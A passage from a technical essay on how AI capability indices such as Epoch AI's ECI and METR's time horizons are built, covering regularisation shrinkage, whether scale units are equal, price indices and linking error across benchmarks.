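In the second row, the estimate implies scores of about 93% instead of 98%. These errors add less to the sum than the reduction in the penalty subtracts, so the software returns the lower estimate. The model's estimate falls by 0.41 units, which is about ten ECI points or nine months of progress at the paper's overall rate. The estimate for a weak model with seven scores of 2% would rise by the same amount. The real effect is probably much smaller for most models, because few have only extreme scores, and in a joint fit the difficulties and slopes would adjust too.

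At the bottom of the scale, such a pull would make early progress look too slow. When Ho and colleagues included the sparse data from before 2023, GPT-3 came out 0.6 units below GPT-4, and GPT-4 1.0 unit below GPT-5. If the penalty had raised GPT-3 by 0.3 units, the true gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would be 0.9 units, nearly equal to the later one. The pull would also make recent progress look too slow at the top, so a steady rise would look slow at first, faster in the middle and slow again at the end, and people could mistake the last part for a plateau.

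Shrinkage probably doesn't fully explain the 2024 acceleration that Ho and colleagues found. They point out that Kwa and colleagues' time horizons, measured with a different method, show an acceleration of similar size.

The code is public, so the effect of the penalty is easy to check. Someone could refit the same scores with penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and see whether the oldest and newest models move towards the middle as the penalty grows. Ho and colleagues' robustness tests vary the required overlap, the reference benchmark, the choice of benchmarks, the shape of the curve and the period, but not the penalty. The case for shrinkage in their scale therefore rests on how the penalty works and has not been tested directly.

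However, refitting can't replace missing information. In a toy model in *a benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest FrontierMath problems gives an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. If those margins are standard errors, and the true ECIs of the models being compared have a standard deviation of 4 points, the reliabilities are 0.97 and 0.5. Removing the pull would remove the bias from the second estimate but leave it very uncertain, and only a harder test would reduce that uncertainty. Weak models, both old and small, need more scores on easy tests. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a member of the team said that they prioritise frontier models, so coverage of smaller ones is "spottier".

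### METR's penalty stretched the scale instead

A penalty can stretch a scale instead of compressing it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an example. Until March 2026, METR's software penalised the square of each model's slope, which made every curve of success against task length a little too flat.

Suppose a strong model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks in the middle of the suite, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.5 with each doubling of task length. Its success rate falls to 50% at 2.8 doublings above the middle, which is its horizon. If the penalty flattens the slope to 0.45, the estimated horizon is 3.1 doublings above the middle, which is 24% too long. A weak model that succeeds 20% of the time on the same tasks has a horizon 2.8 doublings below the middle. The flatter slope puts it 3.1 doublings below, which is 19% too short. The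 penalty therefore widens the estimated gap between the two models and makes progress look faster than it is.

When METR removed the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, and earlier models' changed less. This is the closest evidence from AI that a penalty can change the shape of a trend. The penalty had stretched the top of the scale, so we shouldn't assume that penalties always compress it. If the Rosetta Stone penalty acts mainly on slopes, it could stretch that scale too.

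Noise in human completion times may also stretch the top of METR's scale. By METR's estimate, 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates, and pulling extreme times towards an average would make them more accurate. Correcting the overestimates could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

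Pulling estimates together can also improve predictions. When METR pulled the models' slopes towards their common average instead of towards zero, predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger. Some pull is therefore acceptable, as long as the data rather than the pull determine the distances people care about.

### When the starting assumptions set the score

Epoch AI's newer Bayesian method has no L2 penalty, and its very wide starting range for capabilities barely pulls estimates towards the middle. It may instead place models at the floor too low, because a zero score is compatible with very low capability values, which pull down the published average.

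Other Bayesian scales make stronger assumptions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) rebuilt the index with four skills instead of one and added groups of people as test-takers. Only 6% of the cells in its table contain scores, and repeated runs produced different estimates until the researchers added two assumptions. The first ranks the groups of people, so that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill. Under the second, each release in a model family is expected to improve on the last, by more if the gap between releases is longer.

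The assumption about releases pulls each model's estimate towards its family's expected path, not towards one average for all models. A release that made no progress would look a little better than it was, and an unusual jump would look smaller. The assumptions improved predictions of scores left out of the fit, which is a good reason to use them, but they can't replace missing test results.

The skill the researchers call Legacy QA shows this. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely were last used on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which scored around 90%. With no newer scores, the assumptions determine where recent models are placed, and people rank above the best AI models on these old question-answering tests. The researchers call this lead an artefact of the data and leave the skill out of their forecasts. For the other skills, they include only models whose capability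 they can estimate fairly precisely, but they exempt some frontier releases, which are the models most likely to have few scores.

### Have the leading models really converged?

In the Rosetta Stone paper, the ten best models are within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly five ECI points. Compression could produce such a tight group, but so could real convergence, since companies hire from each other, read the same research and buy similar chips.

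The group could also look tighter simply because there are more models. If capabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 20 models is on average about 1.8 units above the tenth best. With 200 models from the same curve, the difference is only 1.1 units. Any claim of convergence should therefore be based on a comparison of the same number of companies at each date, using each company's best model.

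The most useful data would be scores for all the leading models on a new test where none of them scores near 0% or 100%. If that test had WeirdML's slope of 0.08, two models five ECI points apart should score about 55% and 45%. If the best model instead scored 70% and the tenth-best 30%, either the index would be compressing the top or the test would depend on a skill that the index gives little weight. Repeating the comparison on several unrelated tests would help distinguish these explanations.

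The analyst would have to estimate the new test's slope from models further down the scale. If the estimate came from the leading models' existing scores, a wide gap on the test could be fitted as a steeper slope, which would hide the compression. For the same reason, Yen's pattern is worth looking for in AI data. If slopes get steeper as benchmarks get harder while the models bunch up, the scale may be shrinking, although newer benchmarks could also have steeper slopes because their questions are more alike in difficulty.

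Near the top of the scales, the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5 is relatively small on the ECI compared with CAISI's scale. Compression at the top of the ECI could explain this difference, but so could CAISI's choice of benchmarks, and the ECI's intervals for these models are wide. Fitting both equations to the same models and tests would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

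## Do equal steps on the scale mean equal gains?

A scale has ordinal meaning if only the order of its scores is meaningful, and interval meaning if equal differences in score represent equal differences in what it measures. If the ECI has interval meaning, a gain from 130 to 140 is as large as a gain from 140 to 150. If it has only ordinal meaning, we know that a model at 150 is better than one at 140, but not by how much. Many popular claims about AI progress, such as the claim that it has sped up, require a scale with interval meaning.

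### The same scores from a stretched scale

The zero and unit of a capability scale are arbitrary, and its spacing is partly arbitrary too. We can stretch the scale unevenly without changing any predicted score, as long as we change the response curve to match.

Suppose three models have capabilities 0, 2 and 4, and we replace every capability C and difficulty D with e^C and e^D. The models are now at 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and the one-parameter formula becomes

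P = C′ / (C′ + D′),

where C′ and D′ are the stretched values. On the old scale, the strongest model has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 2. On the new scale that question has difficulty 7.4, and 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4) is also 88%. All the other predictions match too, so no test results could favour one scale over the other. But the two steps between the models are equal on the old scale, and on the new one the second step is more than seven times the first. The models' order never changes, because stretching can't move one model past another.

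The psychometrician Frederic Lord published a stretched scale in 1975, as Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, recounts. Lord wanted a scale on which a question's slope had no correlation with its difficulty, and he found one by replacing each ability θ with a value proportional to

−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³.

The step from 1 to 2 on the original scale is then about three times as long as the step from −2 to −1. Lord saw no firm basis for preferring either scale.

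### Can a scale earn equal units?

Many researchers who use the Rasch model think it produces equal units. *Promoting the Rasch Model* collects their statements, including the claim that the analysis converts ordinal scores into measurements with equal units if the data fit the model.

The best argument for this view comes from conjoint measurement, a theory from the 1960s that builds a scale by trading one factor off against another. Suppose model 1 scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model 2 scores 50% on a hard one. The gap in ability between the models exactly offsets the gap in difficulty between the benchmarks. If model 3 scores 80% on the easy benchmark and model 4 scores 80% on the hard one, the gap between models 3 and 4 offsets the same difference in difficulty, so it is as large as the gap between models 1 and 2. We can work this out from the equal scores alone, without knowing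 the shape of the response curve.

This gives a consistent scale only if other pairs of benchmarks lead to the same conclusion. If they do, Ballou argues, it's a mistake to call a stretched scale just as good because it predicts the same scores. On the exponential scale above, two gaps that make up for the same difference in difficulty have different lengths, so the distances no longer match the trade-offs.

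Some defenders of the Rasch model say that only a one-parameter model can have this property, because its curves never cross. That would rule out the ECI, whose benchmarks have different slopes. Ballou thinks this claim is too strong, because the theory can be extended to cover different slopes if the data meet extra conditions.

The main objection is that researchers rarely test properly whether real data meet the conditions. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychometricians simply assume the traits they measure come in amounts, when they should treat this as a hypothesis. Ballou thinks real test results are highly unlikely to meet the conditions exactly. He adds that each pupil answers so few questions that a statistical test could easily miss violations.

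Domingue (2014) describes the same difficulty in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*: the theory is about true chances of success, but we observe only answers that contain error. He improved a Bayesian method for this problem, tried it on simulated data and applied it to a reading test. His 2012 dissertation of the same title found that fitting the Rasch model to some kinds of non-Rasch data compresses the scale at lower abilities, although the effects were small in simulations of how schools use test scores.

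An AI scale would be hard to check this way. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* studies the method with 250 and 1,000 test-takers. Epoch AI's September table has 264 models, but no benchmark covers all of them, and many are close variants of one another.

### Equal units of what?

Even if a scale passes the test, its equal units may measure something other than what we want to measure. Ballou showed 108 staff and students at a school of education two sets of seven mathematics questions. One set needed little more than simple addition and subtraction, and the other included fractions, algebra and solid geometry. He asked them to imagine one pupil who could answer two of the easy questions and another who could answer two of the hard ones, and to say which would have to learn more mathematics to answer all seven in their set. On the testing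 company's Rasch scale, both pupils need the same increase in ability. Only 15 people said the pupils would have to learn the same amount, while 47 chose the pupil with the hard questions, 13 chose the pupil with the easy ones and 33 said it was impossible to tell.

He explains the disagreement with a factory in which a worker's output depends only on the share of time she spends working and the share of time her machine runs. Suppose three workers are busy 25%, 50% and 100% of the time. Each step from one worker to the next doubles output on any machine, so conjoint measurement makes the two steps equal. An engineer with a stopwatch would say the second step is twice as large, because it adds 50 percentage points of working time instead of 25. Both methods give an interval scale, and the employer has to decide which one suits her purpose.

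Human completion time gives AI researchers a stopwatch of this kind. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and fitted the relation

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

For three OpenAI models it gives these values:

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the fitted relation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
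| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

The two steps are nearly equal on the capability scale, at 0.49 and 0.56. In minutes they are 19 and 158, so the second step is about eight times the first. In doublings of the horizon they are nearly equal again, at 2.6 and 3.0.

Someone who wants to know how much longer a job she can hand over would look at the minutes. A forecaster would probably prefer doublings, because the long-run trend is close to a straight line in doublings. Neither is wrong. (These horizons are also only approximate. METR's own estimate for GPT-5 was 137 minutes, and an error of 0.1 in capability changes the result by about 45%.)

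### A straight line fits as well

The spacing depends on the response curve, so Ho and colleagues tried a different one. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%:

score = α(C − D), cut off at 0 and 1.

The researchers fitted each curve to nine tenths of the scores and used it to predict the rest. In these predictions, the straight line had an R² of 0.868 and the S-curve had 0.864. The AIC, another measure of fit, slightly favoured the S-curve. They concluded that the two perform about equally well.

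The curves can nevertheless give quite different distances. This table shows where four models would be if we judged them on a single benchmark, with both curves equally steep at a score of 50%:

| Score | Position on the S-curve | Position on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.92 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.52 |
| 95% | 3 | 1.81 |

The S-curve makes all three steps equal. The straight line makes the last step less than a third of the first.

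In a joint fit, the difference is probably much smaller, because most models have some scores in the middle range, where the curves nearly agree. It matters more for models whose scores are mostly near the floor or ceiling. With exact scores on enough overlapping benchmarks, we could find the spacing from equal scores alone, without choosing a curve. The existing data are too noisy and patchy for that, so the spacing depends partly on which curve we choose.

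Ho and colleagues compare how well the curves fit, but not the distances between models that they produce. The code is public, so someone could fit both curves and check whether the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 stays slightly larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

### The defence from outside evidence

The best argument for the scale's spacing is that it agrees with measurements that weren't used to fit it. When Ho and colleagues compared capability with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a straight line fit with an R² of 0.85. They fitted the line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Individual benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that shared enough models with METR's data.

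This is good evidence that the scale isn't badly distorted, but it can't rule out a moderate stretch. Suppose models are spread evenly from Claude 2's 1.40 to GPT-5's 2.65, and we replace each capability score with its exponential. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 becomes nearly twice the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, but a straight line fitted to the new scores against the old ones still has an R² of 0.97. A stretch that large could easily go unnoticed in a relation as noisy as the one with time horizons.

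Time horizons may also be unevenly spaced. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. In the fitted relation, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 lies entirely within that range.

A second comparison uses training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in a family share their data and training methods. A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.41 units in the first LLaMA family, 0.46 in LLaMA 2 and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1.

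The lower figure for the newest family could mean that the scale is compressed higher up. It could also mean that extra compute helped those models less, and with four models in each family, chance could explain part of it. Ho and colleagues don't know the reason. Capability also need not rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. A scale on which horizons and compute both follow roughly straight lines is convenient for forecasting, but that doesn't show that its units represent equal gains in capability.

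### Which claims survive a stretch?

*Between Ordinal and Interval Educational Score Scales*, a talk at the Harvard Applied Statistics Workshop, treats test scores as somewhere between ordinal and interval, and proposes measuring how much each result depends on the choice of scale.

Ballou examined mathematics test scores from 98,760 pupils in a southern US state. He gently stretched the scale so that the typical pupil gained about the same amount every year. On the original scale, a pupil at the 90th percentile had to gain 0.95 times as much between grades 2 and 3 as a pupil at the 10th percentile for both to keep their percentile ranks. On the stretched scale, the ratio was 7.9. An evaluation of teachers could therefore depend heavily on which scale it used.

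Some AI comparisons hold up however the scale is stretched. For example, one way to measure how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged was to find the first model to have passed its score and count the months since then. Stretching the scale doesn't change which model that was. Comparisons of the sizes of gains are less secure.

In the fit that includes the early data, GPT-3 scores 1.01, GPT-4 scores 1.62 and GPT-5 scores 2.61, so the steps are 0.61 and 0.99. Ho and colleagues say the second jump was possibly twice as large as the first, but these scores give a ratio of 1.6. They point to the sparse early data, and also suggest that people may have been less impressed by GPT-5 because many notable models, such as GPT-4o and o3, came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

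A moderate stretch of the scale can change which of the two jumps is larger. If we take the logarithm of each capability, the jumps become nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.48. One unit then counts for 2.6 times as much at GPT-3's level as at GPT-5's, which is a considerable distortion but a smaller one than Lord's formula produces between abilities of −2 and 2. A stronger stretch in the same direction would make the first jump larger. So people who felt that GPT-4 was the bigger advance aren't necessarily wrong, even if every score in the data is right.

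To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the capabilities of the best models over time, estimating the date of the bend from the data. The bend fell in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This is an increase by a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of 2 that they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration.

When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, fitting a line that was free to bend wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that one had happened by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. That would turn even odds into a probability of about 72%. The real data didn't quite reach the threshold for a detection. Ho and colleagues recommend treating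 a detection as a reason to investigate further.

The claim also depends on the scale's units being equal. If a unit above the best models' level in April 2024 represented about half as much gain as a unit below it, progress would look steady. A sudden change in unit size at exactly that level would be an odd coincidence, but a gradual change combined with noise could look much the same.

The best independent support comes from time horizons, which are spaced by how long tasks take humans. Kwa and colleagues found that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, making growth 1.75 times as fast. Together, the two results make a real acceleration fairly likely, but its size and date are much less certain. The estimated date is also several months before the first reasoning models, which Ho and colleagues think probably explain why progress over the following year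 beat the earlier trend.

### A price index that changed when the ranking didn't

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much spacing can matter. Zhu asked how quickly AI became cheaper between January 2025 and July 2026. The prices companies posted for individual models fell by only about 7% a year. But new models often offered more capability at a similar price, so a fair index has to estimate the price of a fixed level of capability.

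Zhu therefore built a capability scale from 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks are anchors. Each has at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after, and still separates the later models. The software fits these ten first, then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed while it places everything else. A regression then relates price to capability:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect.

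The month effects show how the price of a given capability changed. The coefficient β is the extra log price that goes with one more unit of capability.

A rough calculation shows how the distances between capability estimates affect the estimated fall in price. Taking the estimates as they stand, the average model on sale improved by 1.48 standard deviations in 18 months, or about 0.99 a year. The typical β was 1.00, so the improvement was worth about 0.99 a year in log price. The average posted log price rose by 0.07 a year as newer models replaced older ones, so log price adjusted for capability fell by about 0.92 a year. Zhu's exact figure, which lets β change over time, is a fall of 0.89 a year in log price, or 59% in price.

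Zhu then checked the anchors for differential functioning, which occurs when an anchor is easier for models from one year than for equally capable models from another. The planned test compared models released before and after each benchmark, but seven of the anchors had almost no earlier models to compare. A second test compared models by year of release, allowing for scores near the ceiling. It could check nine anchors and flagged six: MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and the science test ARC Challenge. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

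Refitting the scale without those six hardly changed the order of the models. Across 496 models, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998. The estimated fall in prices changed much more:

| How the analysis treats uncertain capabilities | Yearly fall in log price, all ten anchors | Without the flagged six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
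| Uncertain estimates pulled towards the average of models new that month | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Estimates used as if exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

Zhu had committed in advance to using the random draws, and with that method the difference could be zero. The draws don't use the prices, which weakens the estimated link between price and capability and so also reduces the effect of changing the scale. Zhu doesn't claim to know which method is correct.

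A ranking can stay the same while the distances between models change a lot. Three models at 0, 1 and 2 would keep their ranks if they moved to 0, 0.1 and 2, but the first gap would shrink by 90%. In Zhu's data, dropping the six anchors barely changed the average improvement in capability. But β fell from 1.00 to 0.48 with the exact estimates, so the same improvement counted for about half as much.

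We can't tell from this which set of anchors is better. Zhu's own audit flagged the six benchmarks as suspect, so the change in the price trend doesn't confirm that they are faulty. The other four anchors are two mathematics tests, WeirdML and METR's time horizons, so dropping the six also removes the anchors for general knowledge and common sense. Part of the change may come from measuring different skills.

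The direction of the result is more robust than its size. In every version, the central estimate of the fall is at least 4.7 times the 0.07 we get by following individual models. However, when we exclude the flagged anchors, two of the three intervals include zero. The fall was also uneven, with two months in 2025 accounting for half of it under the pre-specified method.

The usual checks on a capability scale wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they compare only the order of the models, while the price index also depends on the distances between them. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date and 0.93 with the ECI, but Zhu points out that almost any competent measure would pass such tests.

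## How uncertain is a trend that crosses several benchmarks?

Ho and colleagues put the best models' progress at 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. An interval like this mainly shows how well a straight line fits the capability estimates. The estimates themselves contain at least three kinds of error:

- **Too few questions.** Each model answers a limited number of questions, so its score depends partly on luck.
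- **Too few models.** A limited number of models take each benchmark, so its difficulty and slope are uncertain.
- **Choice of links.** A different set of shared benchmarks or models would put the generations at a different distance from each other. This is called linking error.

### More questions of the same kind

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

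Suppose a model always gets the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions right and the other 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no uncertainty, because another run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy, which covers all questions of the same kind, has a standard error of 4 points, because another 100 questions might include 15 or 25 that it can't answer. *New Report*, an overview of the work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

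The researchers fitted a statistical model similar to IRT to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. Evaluators can use it to tell whether they need more questions or more attempts at each one. The AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging logical arguments. Results varied more from question to question on the table task, which mainly needs more questions. On the logic task, they varied more between attempts at the same question, so repeated attempts would help more there.

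To measure a trend we want generalized accuracy, but even that covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If a software benchmark links two generations of models and developers trained only the later one heavily on software, adding 10,000 more software questions would make the estimated gap very precise, but the estimate would still be wrong for general capability.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose benchmarks differ in how far they favour the newer generation, with a standard deviation of 0.15 units, and questions within a benchmark differ by a further 1 unit. With B benchmarks of n questions each, the standard error of the link is

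√(0.15²/B + 1²/(Bn)).

| Benchmarks in the link | Total questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 100 questions | 100 | 0.18 |
| 1 with 10,000 questions | 10,000 | 0.15 |
| 4 with 100 questions each | 400 | 0.09 |
| 16 with 25 questions each | 400 | 0.06 |

With one benchmark, the error can't fall below 0.15, no matter how many questions the benchmark has. Four hundred questions from several benchmarks give a much smaller error than 10,000 from one.

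### How many models does it take to calibrate a test?

Estimates of a question's difficulty can be very stable when they are based on enough models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions from the answers of 1,000 models. Separate estimates from two random groups of 500 models had a correlation of 0.992. Given that correlation and a standard deviation of 2.24 units across questions, each group's estimate for a question is typically off by about 0.2 units. Such errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of models, so 50 models of the same kinds would give errors of about 0.6 units.

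However, the thousand models include only 50 combinations of model family and size. According to the paper, this is harmless for estimating difficulty. That seems right if we only want to describe this population of models, but a random split puts closely related models in both groups. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that the same questions will be hard for the next generation of models.

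Difficulty estimates can stay biased no matter how many models take the test if the software also estimates each model's capability, because every extra model adds another unknown. The MMLU study avoids this by averaging over the distribution of capabilities. The Rosetta Stone fit estimates each model's capability, but the problem is probably smaller there because most scores average many questions.

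Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four common ways of fitting IRT models. They simulated answers under 18,000 sets of conditions, using realistic difficulties and capabilities from six benchmarks, and checked how well each method recovered those values. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable question estimates and model rankings when few AI models were tested or their capabilities didn't follow a bell curve.

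The capabilities of AI models often don't follow a bell curve, because models come in families and generations. Suppose half the models have a capability of 0 and half have a capability of 4. If a question has a slope of 3, nearly all the weak models fail it and nearly all the strong ones pass it, whether its difficulty is 1.5 or 2.5. We could add hundreds of models to each group and still have trouble telling these difficulties apart, but a few models with capabilities near 2 would help much more.

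### The formula from school surveys

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, reports how countries' results change over time. Monseur and Berezner describe linking error as the third component of the uncertainty in these trends, alongside the errors from sampling pupils and measuring their ability. This error arises because a question can become easier or harder when it is changed slightly or moved within the test, or when schools change what they teach.

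The simple formula for linking error is

linking error = s / √n,

where n is the number of anchors and s is the standard deviation of their difficulty shifts. A shift is the change in an anchor's difficulty between the two groups after we have aligned their scales, so the shifts average zero.

Suppose five benchmarks link two generations of models, with shifts of 0.05, −0.10, 0.20, 0.00 and −0.15. The squares add up to 0.075. Dividing by four (one less than the number of benchmarks) and taking the square root gives an s of 0.137. Dividing that by √5 gives a linking error of 0.061 units. Five benchmarks give only a rough estimate of s, so the 95% interval is about ±0.17, not the ±0.12 that the usual multiplier of 2 would give.

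If a chain has four independent links, each with a standard error of 0.061, the error for the whole chain is 0.061 × √4, or about 0.12. If the chain covers one year, a gain of 0.55 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.79. If it covers four years and the total gain is 2.2, the error is still 0.12, so the error in the average yearly gain is only about 0.03. Linking error therefore matters much more for claims about a single year than for claims about the long-run pace.

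This assumes that the errors are independent. If all four links were off by 0.061 in the same direction, the total error would be 0.24. The formula also doesn't account for any shift that all the anchors share. If leaked questions made all five benchmarks 0.3 units easier for the newer models, we'd mistake the 0.3 for extra capability when we aligned the scales. The shifts left after alignment would be the same as before, so the formula would still give 0.061.

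PISA reduces the error by using many anchors. According to the OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report*, 83 mathematics questions, 103 reading questions and 85 science questions linked the 2015 tests to earlier ones. With the s from our example, 103 anchors would give an error of 0.013. But PISA often asks several questions about the same text, so their shifts may be correlated. If 100 questions come in groups of five and the shifts within each group have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as 45 independent questions. Related benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 could have the same problem.

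For more complicated scales, analysts can refit the scale with one anchor left out at a time and calculate the error from how much the result moves:

linking error = √( ((n − 1)/n) × sum of squared changes ).

In our example, leaving out the anchor with a shift of 0.20 moves the link by 0.05 units, and leaving out any other anchor moves it less. The jackknife formula, which combines these changes, again gives 0.061. The jackknife also works for joint fits with different slopes, so it could be applied to the ECI.

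No single figure covers every kind of linking error. PISA changed how it calculates linking error in 2015, and *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2024) found that the new figure reflects different kinds of uncertainty from the old one and doesn't generalise it. *Estimating linking error in PIRLS* (Martin, Mullis and colleagues) attributes linking error in that international reading test both to changes in the pool of questions and to shifts in the questions that remain. An AI index that adds and retires benchmarks has both sources of error.

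### What happens when we drop benchmarks at random?

When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the Rosetta Stone trend ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54. This range is the closest thing the trend has to a linking error. It is about as wide as the original interval but reflects a different uncertainty, so the total uncertainty should be larger than either. How much larger depends on the share of benchmarks they dropped, which they describe only as "some fraction". For a simple average of independent benchmarks, dropping a share f gives results with a spread of √(f/(1 − f)) times the real error from the choice of benchmarks. The spread would therefore equal the error if they dropped half the benchmarks, but would be only half the error if they dropped a fifth.

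| Share dropped | Rough 95% interval, combining both errors |
|---|---|
| Half | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| A fifth | 0.31 to 0.79 |

These intervals assume that the two errors are independent and that an index behaves roughly like an average. Random removal may also miss the most important changes. In Zhu's price index, dropping six particular anchors halved the estimated link between capability and price, and a random selection would rarely include all six.

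Small differences in the yearly rate add up quickly in a forecast. After three years, trends of 0.43 and 0.64 units per year are 0.63 units apart. In Ho and colleagues' fitted relation between capability and time horizon, that gap corresponds to about a tenfold difference in task length. They forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The paper's error bars on individual models are also easy to misread. Each one shows how far a model's estimated capability can move before the fit becomes 5% worse. This measures how sensitive the fit is to that estimate, but it doesn't give a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value.

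Epoch AI's newer intervals are easier to interpret because the Bayesian fit accounts for uncertainty in the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes as well as in the models' capabilities. But they don't show how the estimates would change with a different set of benchmarks. The paper's estimates differ little from those in the September 2026 index, which gives some reassurance about the models in the earlier table. This is weaker evidence about recent models, because there has been less time to test them on many benchmarks.

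### Costa's audit of the links

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones, but the public data didn't support his analysis, so he audited the data instead, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. He had hoped to relate capability to training compute, but only seven models had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed models in his sample, 19 had no compute estimate, including all of those from 2026.

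His slopes for two links between benchmarks came up earlier, and this table adds how likely each link was to reveal a slope different from 1:

| Link | Shared models | Slope (95% interval) | Chance of detecting a departure from 1 this large | Models needed to detect a 10% departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite to its enlarged suite | 7 | 1.206 (1.021–1.390) | 63% | 31 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro, in log-odds | 6 | 0.976 (0.793–1.159) | 6% | 23 |

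The last column again assumes the same noise and spread in any added models.

For METR, a slope of 1.206 turns a doubling time of seven months on the original suite into 5.8 months on the enlarged one. If a plot took early models' horizons from the original suite and later models' from the enlarged one, progress could seem to speed up where the suites changed. This would add to the existing risk of detecting a bend in a trend where there is none.

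The slope stayed above 1 whichever model Costa left out, ranging from 1.126 to 1.275. At 1.126, however, six models probably wouldn't be enough to rule out a slope of 1. His method also treats the horizons on the original suite as exact, which tends to flatten the slope. If noise accounted for 5% of the variation in those horizons, the true slope would be about 1.27.

The MMLU link looks better, but it provides little evidence that the distances match. Its interval allows them to shrink or grow by more than 15%. The slope also depends on how the scores are transformed. It was 1.04 with the probit, another S-shaped curve, and 1.98 with the logarithm, which is a poor choice near the top because it ignores the 100% ceiling. As Costa points out, MMLU-Pro has different questions, more answer options and more reasoning, so even a slope of exactly 1 wouldn't show that the tests measure the same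 thing.

An evaluator can improve a link without testing 31 models. The standard error of the slope is roughly

noise / (√n × spread of the models' old scores).

Doubling the spread helps as much as using four times as many models. Costa therefore recommends choosing shared models in advance from across the old test's range and from different families. He also suggests repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models, which companies can't withdraw.

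Most of the evidence also comes from one source. METR's enlarged suite supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. By a standard measure of concentration, the sources are as varied as 1.85 sources of equal size. An error in the human completion time for a shared task could affect many of the 52 horizons at once, so adding more models wouldn't average it out.

### When the scale itself changes

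Some revisions change a trend without anyone testing a new model. METR's March 2026 correction, which removed the penalty on slopes, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If a trend shows six doublings in two years and the correction lowers only the last model's horizon by 20%, the doubling time rises from 4.0 to 4.2 months. The correction therefore affects the latest model's horizon more than the trend.

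The correction may also have affected Costa's comparison. He took the horizons for the enlarged suite from METR's site in August 2026, after the correction. If his horizons for the original suite predate it, the correction lowered his slope, and the change of tasks alone would have stretched the scale by a factor of more than 1.206.

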